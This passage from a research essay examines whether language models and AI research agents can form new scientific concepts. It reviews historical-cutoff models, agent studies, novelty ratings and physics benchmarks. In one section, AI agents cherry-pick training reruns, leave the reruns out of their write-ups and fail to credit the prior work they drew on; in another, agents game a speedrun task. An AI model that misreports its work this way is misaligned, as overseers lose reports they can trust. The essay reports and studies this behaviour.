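Luo and colleagues tried a stricter method, fine-tuning TypewriterLM on answers that could use only words from a given passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". In one comparison, judges preferred the better of its two versions 46.5% of the time over Hla's conversational model, which had learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. The stricter method seems workable, but it probably makes the model's answers worse, since TypewriterLM came out slightly behind despite having more than twice as many parameters.

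Selecting the best answers causes a different problem. If a model gives a promising answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who reads 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one. That person also decides which answers are worth keeping, which is a large part of forming a concept. According to Hla's model card, the published version comes from the point in training where its evaluation score peaked, which tends to make the score higher than it would be on new problems. A fair test would require the model to choose one answer itself and then work out what follows from it.

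### Why failure means so little so far

Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Most questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, Hla's base model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
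| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model was probably too weak to discover quantum mechanics. The base model did no better than chance on the harder questions, although some of them may need knowledge from after 1900, and he trained the model further on physics before his experiments. The model can also handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, which is too few to fit a typical physics paper.

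Modern wording also puts historical models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in the style of the 1800s, the score of Hla's base model rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. How a model has learned to answer questions matters even more. Under the stricter scoring rule for historical events, talkie's base version recalled 2.9% of events from before its cutoff, and its conversational version recalled 34.5%. Some of that gain could have come from facts in the fine-tuning material, but a base model evidently can't always produce the facts it has learned.

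Errors in transcribing scanned texts also handicap these models. In controlled experiments by talkie's developers, models trained on old texts transcribed by conventional software reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Equations are harder to transcribe than stories, so the loss is probably greater than average for physics. Newer transcription models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

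Researchers could use the modern twin to judge whether talkie's failure to discover relativity is evidence about its ability to invent concepts. The twin's training text includes many explanations of relativity, so they could ask it to explain the theory and use it to solve problems. If the twin can't do this, a model of the same size and design could hardly be expected to discover the theory, and talkie's failure would not be evidence about invention. If the twin reasons well about relativity but talkie never comes up with it, talkie's failure is more likely to lie in forming the concept.

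### What each outcome would show

If a model reached the equivalence principle without help from leaked text or a revealing prompt, that would refute Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of such a step. It would still leave open whether they can do so at a practical cost.

A success is less convincing if later text may have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model that can invent concepts would pass a test half the time, while a model that can't would pass 5% of the time because of leaks. One pass would then raise the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of 10. If leaks raised the false pass rate to 25%, the factor would be only 2. It would therefore help to repeat a success with a separately built corpus, or to retrain the model without the documents that seem most relevant to its answer.

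A failure shows mainly that one model did not find one concept with the help and number of attempts it had. Even if today's training methods can produce an inventor, a model with 3 billion parameters might pass only once in 100 tests, so its failure would be very weak evidence against those methods. Repeated failures by strong models would be much more informative, particularly if the same models rediscovered easier concepts. Researchers could start by testing for a quantity that summarises a table of measurements, as mass does, and work up to concepts that need a new theory.

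### How capable could these models become?

In April 2026 talkie's developers were training a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. A September paper by Yakura and colleagues still describes the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest historical models and doesn't mention a successor.

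A rough calculation supports this estimate. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so talkie took about 2 × 10²² and GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens for each parameter, so a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. Training that model would also take about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 15 times as many as talkie. Reading the same text about four times works nearly as well as having four times as much text, which could justify using another 16 times as many operations. Better scans would help less, because if the 70% figure acts as a multiplier on computing power, perfect transcription would be equivalent to about 1.4 times as much computing.

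These figures are for text up to 1930, and an earlier cutoff leaves less text to train on. Under the same rule of thumb, halving the text halves the best model size, so the useful amount of computing falls to a quarter. A 1911 model would therefore be weaker than a 1930 model that used all the available text. Later cutoffs would allow stronger models, and Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. But later cutoffs leave only recent concepts to rediscover, and scientists have had less time to learn which of those matter.

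After learning to predict old text, a historical model could be trained further and end up better at reasoning than ChatGPT was in 2022. Old textbooks contain thousands of exercises in algebra, calculus and mechanics, and a simple program could check the numerical answers without revealing any later physics. Developers could use these exercises for reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, provided the model could already solve some of them. They could also give it a calculator, a notebook and many copies of itself to work with, as they do with modern research agents.

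Leading companies now train on tens of trillions of tokens, including a great deal of worked mathematics and computer code that did not exist in 1911. A model trained only on old text will probably remain much less capable than the systems that proved theorems in 2026. It could still show that a text-trained model can form a major concept, but if it failed, we would learn little about what those stronger systems can do.

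## What studies of research agents have found about novelty

Researchers can test the strongest models on work too recent to be in their training data, or ask experts to judge the ideas the models propose.

*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) sorts methods for generating scientific ideas by Boden's three kinds of creativity. It concludes that most methods are combinational or exploratory, and that transformational creativity is "still elusive". But it classifies each method by how it works, without testing whether its ideas are new. Studies that do test a system's output mostly measure weaker achievements than inventing a concept, such as finding a better training method or receiving a high novelty rating.

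### Reinventing a withheld method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training language models that would match one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The withheld method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

In ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program that crashes gets a score of zero, which doesn't tell the model which line was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that many automatic checks also produce text explaining the failure, such as an error message. Its method, SDPO, shows the model its own attempt along with this message, and the model then gives the faulty line a lower probability. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the message towards the ones it gives with it.

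Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15% after comparing scores at similar training times and excluding gains from outside the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

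Someone who read only the agents' own write-ups might have concluded that they had produced two new methods. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. The best of ten such runs will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. Both write-ups also explained in detail how the methods worked but barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on it.

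Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't credit SDPO, although it had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when the researchers gave it the paper.

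These later runs make the first result harder to interpret. A model that thought of something like SDPO, implemented it badly and dropped it would get the same score as a model that never had the idea. The test also covers only one method, which can be described in terms AI researchers already used, since training a model to match another's probabilities was an established technique. Even a perfect score would have shown only that an agent can invent a useful method, not a concept.

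### Research questions without a target score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more open task, which was to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data that a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra computing for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

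The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their originality scores were somewhat better, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The reviewers found new datasets and some new methods, built mainly on earlier work.

Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into trouble. On the second question, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a kind of "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper,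 saw its agent replace each hypothesis it gave up with a smaller and duller one.

This pattern matters more for concept formation than the low scores do. Friction would have stopped the vortices in Maxwell's first model, so he added idle wheels between them. An agent that drops an idea after one small failed test would never reach that second version. Giving up early is sometimes right, as it would have been with Thomson's vortex atoms, but these agents gave up after tests too weak to show whether their ideas could work.

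Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already found their own answers, which they might have preferred. Some leaders of the study had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely soon, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design. However, GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when it attempted the second question with different software. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. If that limit also applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's failure there may understate its abilities.

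Newer models seem to be much better at designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) set eight problems in AI research and had a separate coding agent run the experiments that the tested model designed. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Sherburn fixed the problems in advance, so the test didn't measure the ability to pick interesting ones, and the model could see from a score how well it was doing.

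Agents can also improve a score without a new idea. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both beat the solution they started from, but most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule.

### When unfamiliar wording looks like novelty

Many ideas have no built-in score, so researchers often ask experts to rate their novelty. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible.

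The same team then had people carry out some of the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each project. New reviewers then scored the finished work out of 10, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
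|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 ideas, those differences could be due to chance.

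Reviewers of the written proposals had often assumed that the experiments would succeed, which helps explain why the effectiveness scores fell. It doesn't explain why the novelty scores fell too, because a failed experiment doesn't make a method less new. The novelty scores must have reflected something besides novelty. Either the first reviewers overrated the novelty of the AI ideas, or disappointing results led the second group to lower all their scores.

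Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, show that reviewers can overrate an idea when they don't recognize that it copies earlier work. They asked 13 experts to read 50 AI-written research documents, assume that each one was copied, and look for the source. When an expert reported heavy borrowing, the researchers emailed the supposed source's authors. These authors confirmed the borrowing in 12 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% when it included cases where the source's authors could not be reached. In seven of the 12 confirmed cases, the proposed method matched existing work part by part. The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original.

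One of the copied proposals was a showcase example in the 2024 study. It proposed using a "resonance graph" to measure how uncertain a language model is. An earlier paper had proposed the same technique with a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table recording how strongly each pair of items is connected. The two terms are interchangeable here, like "valency" and "degree". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed that the technique was the same.

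A reviewer can tell that an idea is old only by remembering or finding the earlier work, and usually recognises that work by its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has changed, the idea seems new. Language models make this mistake more likely because they can draw on far more literature than any reviewer has read and reword it fluently.

Software also often misses copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Language models recognised the copying about 89% of the time when they were shown a copy with its source. When they had to find the source with a literature search, the rates fell to 51% for one model and 69% for another. Two specialised tools, tested on 36 of the copies, caught none. The hard part is therefore finding the right paper, since comparing two ideas is fairly easy. Using AI reviewers may make copying even harder to catch, since *Measuring the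 Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they pay less attention to novelty than human experts do.

The experts in the plagiarism study did not search for the sources of human proposals, so the study can't show that people borrow less. The experts may also have overestimated copying because they were looking for it. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale. The 24% figure already includes these corrections.

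Some of the other findings don't depend on wording. Epoch AI measured how much a training method improved a model, and renaming the method wouldn't change the result. The rejections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are also fairly reliable, because unfamiliar wording tends to make work look more original, and these reviewers had spent months on the same questions. The 2024 finding that AI ideas are more novel is much less reliable. Two of its four showcase proposals were copied or heavily borrowed, and the AI ideas lost their advantage in novelty once people carried them out.

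### Asking for new concepts directly

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, come closest to testing concept formation, because they asked models to produce new scientific and technical concepts. They gave three language models 450 terms from communications engineering, electromagnetics and AI. In half the conditions, the models proposed a related concept directly, while in the rest they broke the original concept into parts, changed some of them and put it back together. The models proposed 32,400 concepts in total. Eight researchers from the team rated a sample of 360, with three raters for each concept.

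The study focuses on ideas that existing evidence can neither confirm nor refute. Of these, 17 ideas (4.7% of the sample) scored at least 4 out of 5 for both novelty and plausibility, a group the study calls "Region A". Another 64 met the novelty cutoff but not the plausibility cutoff, so about one in five of the 81 ideas rated highly novel was also rated plausible. The size of Region A depends heavily on the cutoff, since raising the minimum plausibility score to 4.5 left only six ideas.

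One Region A idea, "Neural MIMO Networks", borrows from massive MIMO, a radio technique in which many antennas handle several streams of data at once. The model replaced the antennas with layers of a neural network that process sets of features in parallel. But ordinary image-recognition networks already do this, so the central idea may be an old one with a new name. Another idea, for error-correcting codes based on quantum entanglement, received the highest possible novelty score, although it would break the laws of physics by sending information faster than light. The ratings show that models can produce ideas that sound new and sensible to experts, but not that 4.7% of the ideas were new concepts.

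A second experiment compared a model's concepts with published ones. Yan and colleagues collected 20 concepts from papers published in 2024 or later, each of which combined an idea from communications with one from AI. They separated the two ideas in each concept and gave all 400 possible pairings of a communications idea with an AI idea to a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. The model wrote a combined concept for each pair. GPT-4o then compared the 20 concepts from the original pairings with the published ones and judged that 17 matched.

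The 85% success rate is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had already done the hardest part. A model given "knowledge graph" and "wireless communication", for example, will almost inevitably describe a communication system that uses a knowledge graph. The model also did not have to identify the 20 pairings that researchers would go on to publish. A random selection of 20 from the 400 pairings would include one of these on average. GPT-4o's plausibility scores might not have helped much with the selection, since even the concepts that matched no published one scored an average of 3.23 out of 4.

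This experiment is much less vulnerable to changes in wording, because the judge compared full definitions. It is reasonable evidence that even an old model can work out what a combination of two ideas would be. But every target was a recombination by design, so the experiment couldn't have detected an expressive addition. It also didn't test whether a model can find suitable parent ideas on its own, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

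### Hiding part of the problem

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI systems more creative by initially giving them less information about a task. The name comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 theory that creative thinking involves producing varied ideas without knowing which will work, then keeping the good ones. In the first stage of the method, a model proposes an idea after seeing only a limited description of the task, then sees the full description and writes a program based on the idea. In the second stage, another model, trained on the results of earlier proposals for the same task, decides which new programs are worth testing.

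The researchers score each proposal by

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

where p is the probability that the model would produce the same idea again, u is how much the idea improves the result, and v is how strongly existing knowledge suggested that it would work. An AI judge estimates v and sorts the ideas into groups that express the same thing. In practice, the researchers replace 1 − p with a logarithmic score for originality. With 112 proposals, an idea that appears once scores 1, one that appears ten times scores about 0.51, and one that appears every time scores 0.

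Xu and colleagues state that this measures how rare an idea is among a model's own proposals, not whether it is new to science. Natural selection would get no credit for originality if a model reached it in all 112 attempts, but a method copied once from an obscure paper would get full credit. The grouping is also imperfect. Human experts thought that 27% of the pairs the AI judge had separated were the same idea.

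Across five models and 12 scientific tasks, hiding information raised the average creativity score of the top 1% of proposals from 0.462 to 0.530. Most of the gain came from originality and non-obviousness. The best of three other prompting methods reached 0.429. The scores of the most useful proposals rose only from 0.524 to 0.571, with a standard error of about 0.04 for each figure. The selection stage could discard half of the proposals and keep 82% of the most useful 5%, compared with about half if it discarded at random. But it had learned from 40,733 earlier proposals for the same tasks, and nobody would have such proposals for a new problem.

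Adding both stages to an existing AI research system improved its results on all five tasks. One task was to find genes whose activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. The winning program borrowed a technique that chemists use to find the easiest path for a reaction. It lets each gene's pattern spread like heat and measures how much the spreading differs from that of random noise. The program scored 0.918, compared with 0.906 for the original system and 0.853 for the best existing method. This is a good example of Boden's combinational creativity, and the score confirms that the borrowed technique is useful.

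Another program, inspired by an exotic state of superconductors, looks for unusual entries in tables of data. It raised the score from 0.629 to 0.679. The program combines two measures of how unusual an entry is and adds an oscillating correction where the two disagree. The analogy may well have suggested that correction, but a statistician could describe the program without mentioning superconductors.

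## What a test for a new concept should measure

A test for a new concept should follow the definition by checking whether the concept is missing from the existing vocabulary and whether it helps explain things. Researchers can measure both, though every measurement can mislead. Such a test would be better than reviewers' novelty ratings, which can't establish that an agent has invented a concept because unfamiliar wording raises them.

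### Novelty and usefulness

Testers can check novelty by searching earlier work and, if the developer allows it, the model's training data. They should search for what the concept does, since the agent may have renamed an old idea. A match can prove that the concept is old, but a search that finds nothing may have missed the relevant paper.

When the training data are closed, researchers can test what a model remembers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave fourteen models the input and output variables for 118 scientific problems and asked for the best published formula, without showing any data. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of a model's five answers matched it. Eleven formulas were recalled by every model, and 46 were recalled by none. Even those 46 may not rule out recall, because a model that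 can't produce a formula from a bare description might still remember it when it sees familiar data.

Compression measures how much shorter a set of laws or proofs becomes once the concept has a name. If a 12-symbol expression appears 30 times, a one-symbol name saves 330 symbols, or 317 after subtracting a 13-symbol definition. This detects ideas that recur, but an abbreviation for any common phrase would also pass. Passing this way is harder if the text to be shortened includes the observations, as when one mass per body replaces a large table of acceleration ratios. Even then, a system can score well by merging two concepts that science needs to keep separate.

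A new concept should also help with problems other than the one that prompted it. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this with sets of three simulated worlds. A mechanism from the first world also acts in the second, but on different variables. The third world is identical to the second except that a different mechanism replaces the shared one. Agents that started with a correct program for the first world solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. They solved the third in 2 of 42 attempts, compared with 1 of 64 for the other agents.

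The third world matters because any well-written program might have helped the agents, whatever mechanism it described. But the researchers supplied most of the correct programs. Agents found their own in only six cases. They then solved the second world in five of those six, compared with two of six for agents that started fresh.

Another option is to forbid agents from using the concept and see whether their performance falls. If the concept is definable, an agent can write out the definition each time instead, so the drop should shrink when the agent gets more time and memory. Extra time shouldn't help if the concept is an expressive addition, which can't be defined in existing terms. Agents may also evade the ban by using the concept under another name, or do worse because a ban is distracting. Researchers can check for distraction by forbidding an equally common but irrelevant term in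 a comparison group.

Teaching shows whether a concept is explicit enough for others to use. The study of grandmasters and AlphaZero had no control group, but a good test needs one. It would need about 70 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the grandmasters', from 25% to 47%, and more if each person answers several questions. The control group should practice just as much, on equally surprising examples that don't share a concept. Researchers should also check that the learners sort new cases the same way.

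### Uptake and the disruption index

Later use by scientists is the best evidence that a concept matters. The usual way to measure it is with citations. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the CD index, also called the disruption index. As *Dimensions* (2023) explains, a paper counts as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the papers it built on. The formula is

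CD = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, nⱼ the number that cite both it and its references, and nₖ the number that cite only its references. The result lies between −1 and 1. If 60 papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 120 cite only its references, the index is 40/200, or 0.2.

The main published criticism is that the index depends on how many references papers contain. According to *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), longer reference lists and a growing number of papers increase nₖ, which pushes the index towards zero. In the example, 600 more papers citing only the older work would lower the score from 0.2 to 0.05, even if the new paper had the same influence. Leaving out nₖ gives a score of 0.5 in both cases, but this variant ignores papers that cite the older work but not the new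 paper.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that changes in citing habits distort the index, and argues that these problems undermine claims that science has become less disruptive. In *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, Leibel and Bornmann (2023) reviewed the literature and found inconsistencies and several biases related to time and data. Some variants agree better than the original with other measures of disruption, but Leibel and Bornmann think research evaluation should not rely on any of them until their validity is better established.

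Even an unbiased version would be a poor test for new concepts, because popular software could score highly without introducing one, and scientists often stop citing the source of a concept once everyone knows it. A better test would count the papers that use the concept to state a hypothesis or describe a measurement, whatever they call it and whoever they cite.

### Worlds that no text describes

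Researchers can avoid much of the problem of memorization by inventing a world with its own laws. The agent has to discover these laws by experiment because no text contains them.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones. For example, a force might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses values such as two masses and a distance and reads off the force. In the others, it has to work out the law from a more complicated experiment, with the help of some known equations.

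GPT-5 found a formula of the right form in 75.9% of tasks, but in only 40.3% of those that combined the hardest laws with the most complicated experiments. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for smaller models. The best of these models averaged 72.1% overall and 16.7% on the hardest combination, using a method that records which evidence supports or contradicts each hypothesis.

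To get a perfect score on NewtonBench, an agent would have to find new formulas but would not have to invent new quantities. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the relevant variables are already known. An agent that replaces r² with r^1.5 has discovered a law of the benchmark's world using concepts the task supplied.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of real and altered laws. Some agents receive no observations, so any success must come from prior knowledge or guessing. Given four observations and no candidate formulas, nine models found the exact law in an average of 58.6% of tasks based on classic science, but in none of the altered versions. Familiarity probably explains much of this difference, though four observations are often too few to determine an exact formula. Even when it chose its own experiments, the best model solved only 1.7% of the altered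 classic laws.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, adds new terms to formulas from published research. GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, but an answer that gives the published formula without any of the new terms earns 50%. The agent receives the variables here too.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LongChang, a benchmark that puts agents in a simulated room with balls and boxes without giving them a task. One law of physics in the room may differ from ours. In one scene, a force drives a red ball north, and pushing any movable object pauses the force for a while. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, while eleven other models never did. Its rate rose to 28.6% when it was given a task and a clue, so noticing what to investigate was part of the difficulty.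 An agent can describe these laws in ordinary terms, but the benchmark includes a valuable control, a room with normal physics. Judges rejected 36.1% of the reports on that room for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations.

### Benchmarks with hidden quantities

Some benchmarks hide things that the agent has to introduce for itself. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 worlds of moving particles and scores agents on both their predictions and their explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about a quarter of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five.

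In one world, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs, and neither proposed hidden sources. In their theories, Opus made the visible particles pull harder, while GPT-5.5 added a force towards the centre or made the visible particles follow fixed paths. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration near some particles almost seven times what its theory predicted, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

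However, an invisible particle is no more a new kind of thing than the hypothetical planet Vulcan was. Another world comes closer to requiring a new quantity. Its particles look alike but have three hidden strengths of interaction, one of them repulsive. In all ten of their runs, the same two models gave every particle the same strength.

A test must also give the agent a way to find the hidden quantity. Suppose the force between two particles is F = Aq₁q₂/r², where A is a constant and q₁ and q₂ are hidden charges. If the agent can change only the distance r, doubling A and halving q₁ leaves every measurement the same. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that looks for such cases and reports two worlds in DiscoverPhysics where the top explanation score required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. In those two worlds, all 15 models that predicted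 the motion accurately failed on explanation, compared with five of nine in worlds without this problem.

Unsatz is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of concept formation. It has 80 worlds from 20 areas, including chemical reactions, ecology and networks. The agent chooses experiments within a limited budget and writes a program that may include hidden quantities. Separate software estimates all the numbers in this program, so the score depends on the agent's ideas and experiments. The final program has to predict what happens outside the usual range of conditions, after interventions and over much longer runs.

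GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. In one comparison, nine models succeeded in 71% of attempts at worlds where they could measure everything, but in only 23% where at least one quantity was hidden. Most of the difficulty was in finding the equations rather than in introducing new quantities. When four models tried 18 of the harder worlds again with all the hidden quantities visible, they succeeded in only 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8.

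Unsatz also gives the agent part of the idea. Its language has a built-in way to declare a hidden quantity, and in many worlds the agent can buy a direct reading of one. AI-Newton's templates gave it similar help. Solving an Unsatz world can therefore require a quantity that is new to the task, but the agent already knows that such quantities may exist.

### An illustration with 40 worlds

A hypothetical example with made-up scores shows how researchers could combine these measurements. It uses 40 simulated worlds, each with 12 objects of different sizes and colours. Bringing two objects together makes them glow. In 20 of the worlds, the brightness depends on the objects' sizes and on a hidden property of each object. In the other 20, it depends only on size and colour, through a fairly complicated formula. The researchers don't tell the agent which kind of world it is in.

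The agent can test 25 of the 66 possible pairs of objects and must predict the other 41. It also sees how fast four objects cool and must predict how fast the other eight cool. Cooling depends on the same properties as the brightness, so this second task tests whether the agent can reuse what it found.

Before the test, researchers check that the true law, fitted to 25 pairs, predicts the rest. For worlds with a hidden property, they also check that no formula they can find predicts the rest from size and colour alone.

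The test counts a hit when the agent names a new quantity in a world with a hidden property, and a false alarm when it names one in a world without a hidden property. A control agent, built on the same model, may use any formula based on size and colour but may not name new quantities or store a separate number for each object. Without the ban on stored numbers, it could record each object's brightness next to object 1 and use that number in place of the hidden property without naming it.

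| Invented scores | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) | Hidden-property worlds predicted | Other worlds predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | 15 | 2 | 14 | 17 |
| Control agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Curve fitter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Renamer | 18 | 17 | 1 | 16 |

The inventor usually names a new quantity only in worlds that need one. If it had named its 17 quantities without regard to the type of world, at least 15 would have been in the 20 worlds that need one about once in 29,000 tests. The control agent does just as well in the ordinary worlds but almost always fails in the worlds that need a new quantity. The new quantities therefore seem to explain the inventor's success, and banning them did not make the model worse in general.

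The curve fitter might match all 25 pairs it tested in every world with a long formula that has many constants. Its failure on the untested pairs shows that it found no usable substitute for the hidden property. It would have scored as high as the inventor on a test that checked only the original 25 pairs.

The renamer has the most hits, but its false alarms are almost as common. It might call an object's size its "glow capacity". Researchers can check for renaming by replacing each new term with a formula in size and colour. If the predictions stay the same, the term added nothing that the agent couldn't already express.

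Real results would probably be less clear. An agent might score 12 hits and 8 false alarms, but chance alone would produce at least that large an excess of hits about 17% of the time. Forty worlds are enough to detect a strong ability, but detecting a weak one would take a larger test.

Modern models also know about mass and charge, so they may quickly guess that each object has a hidden number. Harder simulated worlds could have a quantity that passes between objects when they touch, or one that belongs to a pair of objects rather than to either one. Success there would be more impressive, but researchers can only program quantities they already know how to describe. The test can therefore show that an agent added a concept to the vocabulary it was using, but not that it can invent a kind of concept nobody has thought of.

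### Concepts that take decades to prove useful

One objection to short tests is that nobody can judge a concept in a few weeks. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A citation count taken after five years would have missed one of the main sources of the gene concept. Short tests can also favour concepts that are later abandoned. Caloric would have done well on several of them because it helped chemists organise many observations and was easy to teach.

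This is a good reason not to treat a short test as a measure of a concept's importance or truth. But it can show that an agent formed a concept it had not been given, needed it to make accurate predictions, and could use it on a second problem. Whether an agent can invent concepts depends on these facts, even if most of its concepts fail, as caloric did.

Researchers could measure importance separately by keeping a dated list of every concept that agents propose and checking it after ten or twenty years. The list would have to include concepts that looked useless, so that researchers count the failures too.

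### Concepts that people don't recognise

A machine might also sort the world in a way that makes little sense to people. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity "an open, and potentially unsolvable, problem". They discuss tests in which a system learns from examples in a space with a certain number of dimensions and must then handle a space with one more. But they argue that designing the larger space already takes the kind of creativity the test is supposed to measure.

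Their objection is strongest against tests that compare an agent's explanation with an expected answer, as DiscoverPhysics does. Scoring predictions leaves more room for unfamiliar concepts. In Unsatz, 230 final programs passed the hidden tests, and 25 of them had a different number of hidden quantities from the true program. A judge looking for the intended quantities might have rejected those 25 despite their accurate predictions. By the same reasoning, an agent in the 40-world test should pass if it predicts well, even if it uses two numbers for each object where the designers used one.

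Real science has no true program to compare a concept with, but researchers could teach the concept to a model from another company. One group of copies would receive the agent's definition, and another would receive an equally long text about the same data that leaves out the concept. If only the first group improved on new problems, the definition would contain something that others can use, even if no person yet understood why it works.
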